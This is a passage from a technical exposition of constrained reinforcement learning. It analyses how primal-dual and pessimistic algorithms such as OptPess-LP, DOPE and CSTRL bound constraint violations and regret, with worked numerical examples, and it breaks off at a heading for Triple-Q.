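In the three-action example with ε = 0.05, D now has an estimated cost of 0 and the agent aims for 0.35, so it plays B with probability 0.58 and D otherwise. The true cost is 0.43, slightly over budget. But the agent plays D in about 40% of episodes, so D's margin shrinks quickly. Once the margin is below 0.1, after 1,800 visits in total, the tightening outweighs the remaining optimism and every later policy is within budget. As the margin approaches zero, the true cost approaches 0.35 and the reward approaches 0.6875.

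That is still 0.0625 short of the best reward, and with a fixed ε the loss is permanent. Liu and colleagues (in the 2021 paper) therefore shrink ε during training:

εₖ = 5H² √(S³A) (log(k/δ′) + 1) / √(k log(k/δ′)), with δ′ = δ/(16S²AH).

In the two-action example with δ = 0.05, εₖ falls to 0.1 after 100,000 episodes. Together, these tightenings offset the violation from optimistic costs, so the signed total violation stays below a constant independent of K.

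Their algorithm also uses a dual step size of 1 and divides λ by (τ − c0)H√k in the policy update. In the example, a constant quotient of 1.6 corresponds to λ = 48 at episode 10,000 and about 152 at episode 100,000. A plot of λ would make the constraint look steadily harder to meet, although the quotient has not changed.

Liu, Li and Yang use a fixed ε. To find a policy within α of the best reward that also meets the budget, they set ε to α × slack/(2H), where slack is the largest that any policy has. In the example, α = 0.1 gives ε = 0.015, which lowers the reward by 1.6 × 0.015 = 0.024. The estimation error has to stay below ε, which is smaller than α, so their algorithm needs more episodes, by a factor of H²/slack². If small violations are acceptable, they raise the budget instead, which removes the dependence on slack. In the two-action example with no slack, raising the budget from 0.1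 to 0.15 gives A a slack of 0.05 and brings the unbounded set of optimal multipliers back to the single value 1.6.

Tightening is also useful without a bonus. Ding and colleagues tighten the constraint in a method whose error after T updates falls as 1/√T, and choose the tightening to cancel that error. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) tightens the budget in a method that estimates the Lagrangian's gradients from samples, without a transition model.

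### Adding the bonus in both updates

Optimistic costs are unsuitable if early violations are unacceptable. The alternative is to use C⁺ in both the primal and dual updates, so that λ weights the same pessimistic cost that the dual update compares with the budget. Wu and colleagues' deep-learning method does this with an upper bound from several cost critics.

An agent that adds the bonus can still try uncertain actions if it has a safe action that costs less than the budget. Suppose the agent knows that A costs 0.1 and has never tried B. Costs are at most 1, so it can treat B as costing 1. Playing B with probability p and A otherwise then has a pessimistic cost of 0.1 + 0.9p, which meets the budget of 0.4 at p = 1/3. The agent can therefore play B in a third of episodes and stay within budget whatever B's true cost is. As it gathers data, the margin b on B's cost shrinks, and the allowed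 share of B, 0.3/(0.5 + b), rises towards 0.6.

The 0.3 in this formula is A's slack. If A cost 0.37, the agent could play B in only about one episode in 21. If A cost exactly 0.4, the agent could never play B, and would never learn whether B was within the cost limit. Efroni and colleagues describe similar older algorithms, which play a baseline policy to build up a budget and then use it to explore. They consider these algorithms too conservative to work well in practice.

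Slack makes it possible to try an uncertain action, but the agent also needs a reason to. In the three-action example it had slack and still ignored D. A larger bonus on the reward can supply the reason. To find the size, go back to A and B, with a margin b on B's cost. The best mixture in the pessimistic problem plays B with probability 0.3/(0.5 + b). If B's reward has an added bonus x, the estimated reward of this mixture is

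0.2 + 0.3 (0.8 + x)/(0.5 + b).

This is at least the true optimum of 0.68 when x ≥ 1.6b. So the reward bonus must be at least λ* times the cost bonus, the amount that exactly cancels the added penalty for cost uncertainty when the multiplier is λ*. For D, a reward bonus of 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 brings the score back to its true value of 0.18, and the agent plays D.

In general λ* is not known, but it is at most H divided by the slack of a safe policy. Yu and colleagues use this ratio to scale up the reward bonus, and the scaling can be very large when the slack is small. Liu and colleagues also have an algorithm that restricts the agent to pessimistically safe policies. In the ten-state problem with a slack of 1, its reward bonus is 41 times its cost bonus.

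The two designs also require different prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues' restricted algorithm needs a strictly safe policy that it can run from the start. Their primal-dual algorithm, which subtracts the bonus, needs to know only the cost of such a policy, but it can violate the constraint in early episodes.

### When even the safest action looks over budget

After 100 visits to each action in the two-action example, the margin is 0.42 and A's pessimistic cost is 0.52. Suppose training uses pessimistic costs in both updates, with η = 0.5 and λ = 1.6. The agent plays A, the dual update records an excess of 0.12, and λ rises by 0.06. The agent keeps playing A and λ keeps rising until A has 200 visits and its margin has fallen to 0.3, when λ is about 4.2. After that, λ takes almost 150 more episodes to fall far enough for the agent to play B again. In total, the agent plays A about 250 times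 in a row because the dual update recorded violations that never happened.

The rise in λ helps somewhat here because it makes the agent play A, and A's margin is the one that has to shrink. If the margin doesn't shrink, perhaps because the cost critics keep disagreeing, λ rises without limit and the reward stops influencing the policy. Wu and colleagues point out that this is abrupt in principle, since the best λ in the Lagrangian is infinite if the estimated cost exceeds the threshold by any amount, and zero otherwise.

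A tightened budget can have the same effect. Under Liu and colleagues' schedule, εₖ is larger than the whole budget of 0.4 for about the first 5,350 episodes of the two-action example, so λ rises whatever the agent does. By then the weight on cost in the policy update is above 80, and it returns to 1.6 only after more than 20,000 episodes. In the ten-state problem with a slack of 1, εₖ would take about 200 billion episodes to fall to half the slack, where their analysis of the tightened problem begins.

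Capping λ prevents this build-up, but the cap has to be large enough for the pessimistic problem. In the example, the true slack of 0.3 gives a cap of 1.6. Suppose only A has a bonus, of 0.1, so that the pessimistic price is 2.0. At λ = 1.6, B scores 0.04 and A scores −0.12, so the agent always plays B, at a true cost of 0.6, and the cap keeps λ from rising enough to change this. Here, combining a pessimistic estimate with a cap based on the true slack makes the policy less safe than using no pessimism.

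### When the budget itself is uncertain

So far the agent has known τ exactly. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study agents that have to learn the limit as well. One of their examples is a self-driving car in a foreign country with different traffic laws. In their setting, called a CMDP with stochastic thresholds, the agent observes a noisy sample of the limit at each step, along with the reward and the constraint signal. It averages the samples from the most recent fraction γ of episodes to get an estimate τ̂ with margin

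u = min(H, √(4H² log(mSAHK/δ)/N)),

where m is the number of constraints and N counts the visits in that window.

Their constraint keeps a utility above a threshold, so their pessimistic threshold is the higher one. For a cost budget the signs reverse: the pessimistic budget is τ̂ − u and the optimistic budget is τ̂ + u. The dual update is

λ ← λ + η (C⁻(π) − (τ̂ − u)), clipped to lie between 0 and a cap,

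or the same with τ̂ + u. They compute the cap from the slack under whichever budget the algorithm uses, which avoids the problem with the cap described above.

In the two-action example with 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the agent needs about 6,100 visits to reach a margin of 0.1. If τ̂ = 0.4 and the agent knows the costs, the pessimistic budget of 0.3 gives a reward of 0.52, and the optimistic budget of 0.5 gives 0.84 at a true cost of 0.5. Zuo and He also propose a weighted average of the two budgets, with a weight the designer chooses.

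The pessimistic budget covers error in the limit but not in the cost, because the algorithm still uses an optimistic cost estimate. If the agent also subtracts 0.1 from both costs, the budget of 0.3 produces a true cost of 0.4. That would violate the constraint if the real limit were 0.3, a possibility the margin allows for. It is therefore unsurprising that the paper's bound on the signed total violation grows like √K even for the pessimistic version.

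Zuo and He conclude that pessimistic budgets reduce violations and increase regret, while optimistic ones do the opposite. Their regret bounds support this, since the pessimistic one has an extra factor of up to √(SA/γ) in one term. Their violation bounds support it less clearly, because with a single constraint the two have the same leading terms apart from factors that depend on the slack. The better argument for the pessimistic budget is that, with high probability, every policy that meets it also meets the true one.

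The window is meant to let the estimate follow a limit that changes over time. Averaging only the latest half of the episodes makes the margin about 1.4 times as wide. But the proof that the margin is valid compares the average with a single fixed mean, so it doesn't cover a limit that changes within the window.

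## Zero violation in every episode

Liu and colleagues' restricted algorithm, OptPess-LP, with probability at least 1 − δ keeps the expected cost within budget in all K episodes. The agent has to know a strictly safe policy π0 and its cost c0.

### OptPess-LP step by step

In each episode, the algorithm

1. estimates the transitions, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes, and adds a bonus to both the rewards and the costs;
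2. computes the pessimistic cost C⁺(π0) of the safe policy, and runs π0 if this is at least (τ + c0)/2;
3. otherwise runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among all policies with C⁺(π) ≤ τ.

The policies allowed in step 3 form the pessimistic safe set, and finding the best one is a linear program. Its unknowns are the probabilities that the agent is in each state and takes each action at each step. The total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities. The ten-state problem has 500 unknowns.

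In the two-action example, (τ + c0)/2 is 0.25. If A's observed average equals its true cost of 0.1, the agent plays A for about 800 episodes, until A's margin has fallen to 0.15. It hasn't tried B yet, but B can't cost more than 1, so the agent can play B a fifth of the time (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4).

The safety proof is short. On the good event, C⁺(π) is at least the true cost C(π) for every policy at once. If the agent runs π0, the true cost is c0, which is below τ. If it runs any other policy π, then step 3 guarantees that

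C(π) ≤ C⁺(π) ≤ τ.

So every episode is within budget unless the good event fails, which has probability at most δ.

### When the set excludes the best policy

Showing that the agent also earns a good reward is harder, because the set usually excludes the best policy π*, and the standard regret proof then fails.

Liu and colleagues repair the proof with a mixture. Let D = C⁺(π*) − C(π*) be the amount by which the estimate overstates the cost of π*. Imagine flipping a coin at the start of the episode, and following π* with probability γ and π0 otherwise. Step 3 only runs when C⁺(π0) is below (τ + c0)/2, so the pessimistic cost of the mixture is at most

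γ (τ + D) + (1 − γ)(τ + c0)/2.

This is within the budget if

γ = (τ − c0) / (τ − c0 + 2D).

An ordinary policy, with no coin flip at the start, can reproduce the same visit probabilities, so the set contains a policy equivalent to the mixture. The agent picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward R̃, which is therefore at least γ R̃(π*), even if we count the reward of π0 as zero. The regret proof works again if this is at least the true optimum R(π*), and that requires

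R̃(π*) − R(π*) ≥ 2D · R(π*) / (τ − c0).

R(π*) can be as large as H, so the reward bonus has to be at least 2H/(τ − c0) times the cost error D. D can be twice the cost bonus, because the cost estimate may already be too high by as much as the bonus before the algorithm adds it. The reward bonus therefore has to be at least 4H/(τ − c0) times the cost bonus, plus one ordinary bonus to cover the error in the reward estimate. The agent never computes the mixture, which is used only in the proof.

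In the two-action example after 800 episodes, π* has a pessimistic cost of 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.7. So D is 0.3, γ is 1/3, and the mixture plays B a fifth of the time. The optimistic reward of π* has to reach 2.04 for a third of it to equal 0.68, although no policy can earn more than 1. Counting A's reward of 0.2 in the rest of the mixture lowers the requirement to 1.64. Inflating the reward this much doesn't cause violations because the constraint doesn't use the reward.

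The midpoint (τ + c0)/2 matters for the same reason. If the agent left π0 as soon as C⁺(π0) fell to τ, no slack would remain for mixing, and γ could be close to zero.

### The price in reward

The number of episodes spent on π0 doesn't grow with K, except through logarithms. In each such episode, the pessimistic estimate overstates the cost of π0 by at least half the slack, (τ + c0)/2 − c0 = (τ − c0)/2. Over n such episodes, the overstatements add up to at least n(τ − c0)/2. But every run of π0 collects data in the states that π0 visits, so the sum can grow only like √n plus a constant. Both bounds can hold only up to a limited n, which gives the bound on safe-policy episodes stated earlier.

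Every later episode loses at most the error in the optimistic reward of the policy that the agent ran. The enlarged bonus is about 4H²S/(τ − c0) divided by the square root of the number of visits, and adding up these square roots over K episodes gives something of order H√(SAK). The product is the leading term of the regret bound,

(H³/(τ − c0)) · √(S³AK),

up to logarithms. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier algorithms that allow the violation to grow like √K have regret bounds that are smaller by a factor of H/(τ − c0) or √S/(τ − c0).

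These bounds are not very informative for short runs. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the leading term in the ten-state problem with a slack of 1 drops below the trivial bound of HK only after 50 million episodes.

### DOPE

Bura and colleagues designed DOPE to get the agent off its safe policy sooner. OptPess-LP evaluates every policy in a single estimated model of the transitions. DOPE instead searches over policies and all plausible transition models together, using an enlarged linear program to find the pair with the best optimistic objective whose pessimistic cost is within budget. The agent can then assume that a rarely tried action leads to the most favourable states consistent with the data, which gives it a reason to explore beyond the reward bonus.

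The agent checks the constraint in a model chosen for being favourable, so this isn't obviously safe. The transition part of the cost bonus covers the difference. The chosen model's probability for each next state and the true probability can differ from the estimate by the margin in opposite directions, so they can be twice the margin apart. But both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting H/2 from the future cost in every state doesn't change the difference in expected future cost. The future cost then lies between −H/2 and H/2, so each next state adds at most 2 × H/2 = H times the margin to that difference, which is the amount the bonus contains.

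DOPE runs the safe policy π0 for a number of episodes fixed in advance, of order S²AH⁴/(τ − c0)², instead of testing its pessimistic cost. With high probability, the constrained problem has a solution from then on. For the ten-state problem with a slack of 1, this expression is 5 million, compared with 50 million for OptPess-LP. Yu and colleagues later used a tighter margin to reduce the regret bound's dependence on H from H³ to H^2.5.

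Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on small problems, averaging over 20 runs. In one problem, a wireless base station fills a media buffer of up to 20 packets over 10 steps. It tries to keep the buffer from running empty and can use a fast service in at most 5 steps on average. The safe policy used only a fifth of this budget. DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the budget, while an optimistic algorithm without a pessimistic cost exceeded it substantially. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then slowed to the expected square-root growth, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly at that point. The formulas for the initial phase predict such a gap. Without constants and logarithms, they give about 550,000 episodes for DOPE and 46 million for OptPess-LP. Less cautious safe policies reduced DOPE's regret only slightly.

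### Linear features

A linear program with a variable for every state is impractical when there are many states. Kitamura and colleagues prove the first guarantee of this kind for costs and transitions that are linear in d features, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states. The strongest earlier algorithm for the linear case let violations grow like √K over K episodes of H steps and needed on the order of K^H operations, which is 10⁴⁰ for 10,000 episodes of 10 steps.

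Earlier work on single decisions represented the safe action as a vector and built the estimate so that this action always counted as safe. In an episode of many steps, the safe choice is a whole policy, which may not be a vector. Kitamura and colleagues instead run the safe policy whenever the margin on its constraint value exceeds half its slack. This test uses only the margin, whereas OptPess-LP uses the whole pessimistic cost.

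They show that in the single-decision case the safe policy is played only a logarithmic number of times. Each episode on the safe policy has a squared margin above (slack/2)². By a standard result for linear regression, the squared margins summed over all episodes are at most of order C²d log K, where C is the scale of the margin. Dividing this sum by (slack/2)² gives at most about dC² log K / slack² episodes on the safe policy.

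OPSE-LCMDP, Kitamura and colleagues' full algorithm for episodes of many steps, has regret of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/slack. Every algorithm they survey with this kind of guarantee also has a regret bound that is divided by the slack, and they say it is an open question whether this is necessary. For single decisions, the known lower bound is the larger of √(AK) and 1/slack², so a small slack unavoidably adds some regret, but the added regret might not grow with K.

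### Several objectives

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee to agents with several conflicting rewards, such as speed and energy efficiency. For each reward, their algorithm, CSTRL, takes the gap between the current policy and the best that any safe policy could achieve, and weights it by the user's preference among the rewards. It then tries to reduce a smoothed maximum of the weighted gaps. It doesn't know the best achievable values, so in every round it also runs one extra policy per reward to learn them, and those policies have to be safe too.

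CSTRL uses two different estimates of the cost. To propose a policy, it takes a step towards higher optimistic reward and projects the result onto the policies that meet the budget with the bonus subtracted from the cost, so that the best safe policy remains a candidate. To decide what to run, it computes an upper bound U on the cost of the proposal, using the estimated costs plus the bonus and the worst plausible transitions. It then flips a coin and runs the known safe policy with probability

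ψ = (U − τ)/(U − c0) if U is above τ, and 0 otherwise.

The expected cost is at most (1 − ψ)U + ψc0, which equals τ when U is above the budget. For the policy π* above, U = 0.7 and ψ = 0.5, so the agent runs π* half the time. The mixture in OptPess-LP's proof allows π* only a third of the time, because it uses the pessimistic estimate of A's cost (0.25) instead of the known cost (0.1).

For the same reason, CSTRL doesn't need an initial phase of running only the safe policy. Before it has any data, U is the largest possible cost, which is 1 in the example. So ψ is 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, and the agent explores in a third of the episodes from the start.

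The guarantee applies to expected cost averaged over the coin flip, and some of the policies the flip selects have an expected cost above the budget. This is consistent with a budget on expected cost, but it would be a problem where each deployed policy has to meet the budget by itself.

The bound on the shortfall contains a factor of (H/slack)², while OptPess-LP's bound contains a factor of 1/slack. In the ten-state problem with a slack of 1, the first factor is 100 times the second, although the two papers measure performance differently and both bounds may be loose.

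A second algorithm, PF-CSTRL, explores before it is given the preference. Its reward during exploration is the remaining uncertainty about rewards and transitions, so it explores where data are sparse while following the same safety rule. Afterwards, it can compute a safe policy for any preference from the stored data, without further interaction with the environment.

### What a known safe policy provides

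Without a safe policy to start from, no algorithm can guarantee a safe first episode in general. Suppose the agent has two actions, A and B, and knows only that one costs 0.1 and the other 0.9. The budget is 0.4, and the agent plays B with probability p. If B is the expensive action, the expected cost is within budget only when p ≤ 0.375, and if A is the expensive action, only when p ≥ 0.625. No p satisfies both.

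The assumption that the agent knows the safe policy's cost c0 is easier to drop. An upper bound on c0 that lies below τ is enough for Liu and colleagues' proof, and the agent can obtain one by running π0 and averaging the observed costs. This is safe because π0 is safe even when the agent doesn't know its cost. However, their stopping rule for this phase uses a margin of √(log(2K/δ)/(kH)) after k episodes. That margin fits the average cost of one step, but c0 is the total for an episode, so the margin appears to be too small by a factor of H.

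Li and colleagues use a wider margin, m = H √(log(4nT/δ)/(2t)) after t episodes, where n is the number of constraints and T the number of episodes in the run. The agent ends this phase when the average cost is at least 3m below the budget, and uses the average plus m as its upper bound on c0. The true cost may be as low as the average minus m, so the agent may estimate a slack of 2m when the true slack is 4m. This underestimate multiplies (H/slack)² by at most 4, and violations stay at zero. In the ten-state problem with a slack of 1, 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the phase takes at most about 12,700 episodes.

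If the agent doesn't know any safe policy, zero violation in every episode is no longer guaranteed. Li and colleagues' version for this case first ignores the rewards and looks for low cost. With one constraint, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the cost as the only objective. With several, a second learner shifts the weight towards whichever constraint has the least slack. This phase ends once the total slack over its episodes exceeds a threshold that grows like the square root of the number of episodes. A policy chosen at random from all those run so far is then strictly safe with high probability, and CSTRL uses this random mixture as the known safe policy.

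All violations happen in this first phase, so the sum of their positive parts is at most H times the phase's length and doesn't grow with the length of the run. But the phase lasts on the order of (H⁴S²A + nH²)/ρ² episodes, where ρ is the largest slack of any policy. That is 5 million episodes for the ten-state problem with ρ = 1.

### Whether a plain dual update can do the same

| Algorithm | How it chooses the policy | Role of the multiplier |
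|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | linear program | none |
| DOPE | linear program over policies and transition models | none |
| OPSE-LCMDP | search over a weight λ before each episode | balances optimism about reward against caution about the constraint |
| CSTRL | gradient-like step, projection, then coin flip | weights the rewards against each other |

None of these is a primal-dual algorithm in the sense used so far, meaning one that updates its multiplier once per episode based on the excess cost. CSTRL has a dual variable, but it isn't a multiplier on the cost. Liu and colleagues' primal-dual algorithm can exceed the budget in early episodes.

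A plain dual update is not enough when the primal update solves for the best policy outright, even if the agent knows all rewards and costs exactly. In the two-action example, the agent plays B when λ is below 1.6 and A when λ is above 1.6. Every episode with B has a cost of 0.6, so an agent that never exceeds the budget must always play A, which loses 0.48 of reward per episode. Pessimism and a tighter budget don't help, because they change how often the agent plays B but leave the cost of each such episode at 0.6. Setting λ to exactly 1.6 doesn't help either, because "always B" is then also a best response.

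A policy that varies smoothly with λ avoids this problem. For example, if the agent follows a softmax rule and plays B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(0.8 − 0.5λ)/0.1)), then λ = 1.52 gives 60% B and a cost of 0.4. OPSE-LCMDP also uses a softmax policy, and finds its weight by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of candidate values. The search uses only the agent's estimates, so it finishes before the agent acts. A plain dual update instead takes one step and runs the resulting policy. Gradient-based primal updates also change the policy gradually, so the two-action argument doesn't rule out a safe version with small steps and a tightened budget. That version would need a proof that the policy never overshoots, and none of these papers gives one.

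Another option is to let a primal-dual method propose policies and apply CSTRL's coin flip before running them. Li and colleagues' safety argument needs only a valid upper bound on the proposal's cost, so it would cover proposals from any source. The reward is less certain. In the three-action example, D earns 0.5 at cost 0.2 and the best mixture earns 0.75. If the agent again knows everything and the method proposes B, the coin flip replaces B with A 40% of the time, for a cost of 0.4 and a reward of 0.68.

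If the dual update uses the cost of what the agent ran, that cost never exceeds the budget, so λ stays at 0 and the agent keeps earning 0.68 and never tries D. If the update uses the cost of the proposal instead, λ settles around 1.25 and the proposals alternate between B and D. Every episode is within budget, but the average reward is only 0.59.

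## How the multiplier bounds total violation

A plain primal-dual algorithm will exceed its budget in some episodes, but the multiplier λ adds up the excesses, so we can bound the signed total violation over a whole run, though not the cost of any single episode.

### λ as a running total

In every episode the dual update adds η(Ĉ(πk) − τ) to λ, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. So the new value is never less than the plain sum:

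λₖ₊₁ ≥ λₖ + η (Ĉ(πk) − τ).

Add up these inequalities over K episodes, starting from λ₁ = 0. Every λ between the first and the last appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

Σₖ (Ĉ(πk) − τ) ≤ λ_{K+1} / η.

The sum of the estimated excesses is at most the final λ divided by the step size η, no matter how the algorithm chose its policies. In the two-action example with η = 0.5, the agent starts with sixteen episodes of B, whose excesses add up to 3.2 and raise λ to 1.6. Afterwards λ never exceeds 1.65, so the signed total never exceeds 3.3, however long the run lasts.

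The inequality can be strict because λ is clipped at zero. If the agent underspends while λ is already 0, λ stays at 0, so the unspent budget doesn't offset later increases in λ.

The true costs differ from the estimates, so the true total has one more term:

Σₖ (C(πk) − τ) ≤ Σₖ (C(πk) − Ĉ(πk)) + λ_{K+1} / η.

The sum on the right is the estimation error, and λ_{K+1}/η is the multiplier term. When the agent underestimated both costs by 0.1, all of the violation came from the estimation error. This error was 0.1 per episode, or 1,000 over 10,000 episodes, while λ stayed flat.

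Using the pessimistic cost C⁺ in the dual update removes the estimation error from the bound. On the good event, every C(πk) − C⁺(πk) is zero or negative, so the true total violation is at most λ_{K+1}/η. C⁺ usually overstates the cost, which offsets part of this multiplier term, but a guarantee can't rely on that because the plain estimate may be too low by the entire bonus.

### Why the multiplier term grows

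A larger step size makes λ/η smaller, but a very large one can make the agent oscillate and lose reward. Take η = 10 in the two-action example, with exact costs. The agent plays B, λ jumps from 0 to 2, the agent plays A, and λ drops back to 0 (it would be −1 without the clipping). This cycle repeats for as long as the agent trains. The signed total violation never exceeds 0.2, but the average cost is 0.35 and the average reward is 0.60, so the agent loses 0.08 in reward per episode.

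The general argument runs as follows. With exact costs, πk has the highest Lagrangian value at λₖ, and the best policy π* is within budget, so

R(π*) − R(πk) ≤ λₖ (τ − C(πk)).

An episode can fall short of the best reward only if it leaves budget unspent, and then by at most λₖ per unspent unit. Squaring the dual update and summing over episodes shows that these bounds add up to at most ηH²K/2. For the regret bound to grow like √K, the step size η must shrink like 1/√K. But λ must still rise to roughly λ*, so the multiplier term λ/η in the violation bound also grows like √K.

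In the example with K = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the agent plays B for the first 800 episodes and accumulates a total violation of 160. With K = 1,000,000 and η = 0.001, it plays B for 8,000 episodes and the total is 1,600.

Tightening the budget offsets this violation. If the dual update adds ε in every episode, the same telescoping bounds total violation by λ_{K+1}/η − Kε. With K = 10,000, choosing ε = 0.016 makes Kε equal to 160, which matches the multiplier term. The agent now plays B for about 740 episodes and exceeds the original budget by 148 in total. Over the remaining 9,260 episodes, it stays under that budget by an average of 0.016 per episode, which also totals 148.

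### Bounds from 2020 that grow like √K

The first regret analyses of primal-dual algorithms for unknown CMDPs, by Efroni and colleagues, cover two algorithms. OptDual-CMDP solves for the best policy at each λ, while OptPrimalDual-CMDP takes one gradient-like step per episode. Both subtract the bonus from the cost without tightening the budget, so the estimation error and the multiplier term remain. The bounds for both algorithms on regret and on signed total violation grow like H²√(S³AK), with further factors that depend on the slack.

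OptPrimalDual-CMDP also caps λ, which breaks the telescoping argument because violations no longer increase λ once it reaches the cap. The violation bound has to come from duality instead. Suppose the signed total violation is V and the cap is λmax. Violating the constraint by V can gain at most λ*V of extra reward, but the penalty at the cap is λmax·V. The difference, (λmax − λ*)V, is at most the accumulated learning error, which grows like √K. So V grows no faster than √K, provided λmax is larger than λ*.

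Efroni and colleagues cap λ at the upper bound on λ*, which leaves no room above λ* when that bound is exact, as in the two-action example. If the agent knows the costs and takes small policy steps, λ can rise to the cap of 1.6 while the policy plays B more than 60% of the time. The two actions then tie, the policy stops changing, and every later episode is over budget. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) caps λ at 2H divided by the slack, so the cap is always at least twice λ*.

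OPDOP extends the approach to CMDPs with d linear features, so that the bounds don't depend on the number of states. After each episode, it mixes a little of the uniform policy into the current policy, then multiplies the probability of every action by an exponential of the action's optimistic Lagrangian value. Its regret and violation are both of order dH³√K.

### OptPess-PrimalDual

Liu and colleagues use the shrinking tightening εₖ described earlier to replace the √K bound on the signed total with a constant. The idea came from constrained bandits, where each round has a single decision. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) had already proved zero violation after a number of rounds that doesn't depend on the length of the run.

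The algorithm for CMDPs, OptPess-PrimalDual, starts with λ = 0, and in episode k it

1. estimates rewards, costs and transitions from all earlier episodes, then adds (1 + HS)β to every reward and subtracts it from every cost;
2. computes the policy πk with the highest optimistic reward minus λₖ/ηₖ times optimistic cost, working backwards from the last step;
3. sets λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + C⁻(πk) + εₖ − τ), where C⁻ is at least 0;
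4. runs πk.

The dual step size is 1, and dividing λ by the scale ηₖ = (τ − c0)H√k gives the weight on each unit of cost. Adding 1 to λ raises this weight by 1/ηₖ, so the scaling acts like a step size that shrinks as 1/√k.

Let K₀ be the episode from which εₖ stays at or below half the slack. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order

H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c0) + H⁵S³A/(τ − c0)²,

up to logarithms, and the signed total violation is at most of order

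K₀(H − τ) + H²√(S³A·K₀),

again up to logarithms. K₀ depends on the problem but not on K, so the second bound is a constant.

### Why λ stays under control

The tightenings can cancel λ only if λ grows no faster than they add up. The proof compares the policy the agent runs with the strictly safe policy π0, which the agent doesn't know. Since πk scores at least as well as π0 at the current price,

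λₖ (C⁻(πk) − τ) ≤ λₖ (C⁻(π0) − τ) + 2ηₖH ≤ −λₖ (τ − c0) + 2ηₖH.

The 2H is the most reward that πk can have over π0. (The bonus can push the optimistic reward above H. But if the optimistic cost of πk is still at least c0, the bonuses along its path add up to less than H, so the reward stays below 2H. If the optimistic cost is below c0, λ falls anyway.)

Now divide by λₖ and add the tightening, which is at most half the slack after episode K₀. The change in λ is at most

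−(τ − c0)/2 + 2ηₖH/λₖ.

When λₖ is at least 8ηₖH/(τ − c0), the last term is at most a quarter of the slack, so λ falls by at least a quarter of the slack in that episode. By a drift argument, λ can't climb more than H above this threshold, because it always falls there and changes by at most H per episode.

The ratio λₖ/ηₖ therefore settles at no more than about 8H/(τ − c0), which is eight times the upper bound H/(τ − c0) on the optimal multiplier. One factor of two comes from the optimistic reward, another from letting the tightening use up to half of the slack, and the third from requiring λ to fall at a definite rate.

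Substituting ηₖ gives a threshold for λ of 8H²√k plus lower-order terms. The slack cancels, which is why ηₖ includes it.

Liu and colleagues use a more general lemma from the bandit paper that also covers the case where λ falls only on average. The lemma adds a small logarithmic term to the bound, along with everything λ accumulated before K₀.

### How the three terms cancel

The true signed total is at most the estimation error plus λ_{K+1} minus the sum of the tightenings. Write δ′ = δ/(16S²AH). Leaving out terms that grow more slowly, the proof has

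- estimation error ≤ 8H²√(S³AK log(K/δ′))
- λ_{K+1} ≤ 8H²√K
- Σεₖ ≥ 10H²√(S³AK log(K/δ′)).

The algorithm subtracts a bonus of (1 + HS)β, so its estimate can be too low by almost twice that.

εₖ is the derivative of 10H²√(S³Ak log(k/δ′)) with respect to k, so summing it over episodes gives back that expression. Eight of the ten in the leading coefficient cover the estimation error, and the remaining two easily cover λ because λ lacks the factor √(S³A log(K/δ′)).

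Consider a problem with 5 states, 2 actions, 5 steps, δ = 0.05, a budget of 2 and a safe policy that costs 1. The slack is 1, and the three terms are, in millions:

| Episodes | Estimation error, at most | λ, at most | Tightenings, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 566 | 6 | 707 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1,852 | 20 | 2,316 |
| 10¹¹ | 6,051 | 63 | 7,564 |

Almost all of the tightening covers the estimation error. As a result, the algorithm also tolerates a wrong c0, which enters only through ηₖ. If the designer believed the slack was 20 when it was 1, the bound on λ would be 20 times larger, and the tightenings in the table would still exceed the other two terms together.

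The tightening also causes most of the loss in reward. Following π* but switching to π0 in a fraction εₖ/(τ − c0) of episodes meets the budget τ − εₖ and loses at most H in each switched episode. Summed over the run, the loss is at most 10H³√(S³AK log(K/δ′))/(τ − c0), which is the leading term of the regret bound. The dual fluctuations add only about H√K/(τ − c0).

### How large the constant is

In the small problem, ε₁ is about 7,200, although an episode can cost at most 5. The tightening falls below 5 after about 4.5 million episodes and below the slack of 1 after about 125 million. The slack guarantees that some policy meets the tightened budget only from then on. The proof needs the tightening to be at most half the slack, which takes about 520 million episodes.

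Until then, the theorem gives no useful protection, because it allows every episode to cost the maximum of 5, for a total violation of about 1.6 billion. Adding the tightenings that λ accumulated by K₀ brings the constant to about 2.1 billion. The surplus in the table grows with K and would exceed this constant after roughly 200 billion episodes, when the bound on the signed total drops below zero.

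Without tightening, the same algorithm's bound is the estimation error plus λ. This bound grows as √K, but in this problem it is smaller than the constant bound with tightening for about the first 8 billion episodes.

Despite these figures, the tightening would more likely drive λ up, as in the two-action example, than let the algorithm break its budget for half a billion episodes. If π0 is the lowest-cost policy and the cost estimates are already accurate, λ peaks at about 117 million around episode 125 million. This corresponds to a price of about 2,100, when the optimal price is at most 5. λ then takes until about episode 490 million to come back down, and for all that time the agent would follow the safe policy and ignore the reward. So on this problem the algorithm as written would be useless, though safe except in early episodes where the optimistic estimates are still far too low.

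The figures are of little use for estimating how much tightening a practical algorithm needs. εₖ is large mostly because of the factor √(S³A log(k/δ′)), which covers the crude H·S margin for unknown transitions. If the estimation error were zero, cancelling the multiplier term would require only εₖ = 4H²/√k, which in the small problem falls to half the slack after 40,000 episodes.

The drift argument may fail if the dual update uses a pessimistic cost with this much smaller tightening. The argument requires π0 to be strictly safe under the algorithm's cost estimate, but C⁺(π0) may be far above the budget until the agent has enough data. An engineer could instead keep the 1/√k schedule and scale it down until training works. This keeps the mechanism, but the theorem no longer applies.

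### Triple-Q

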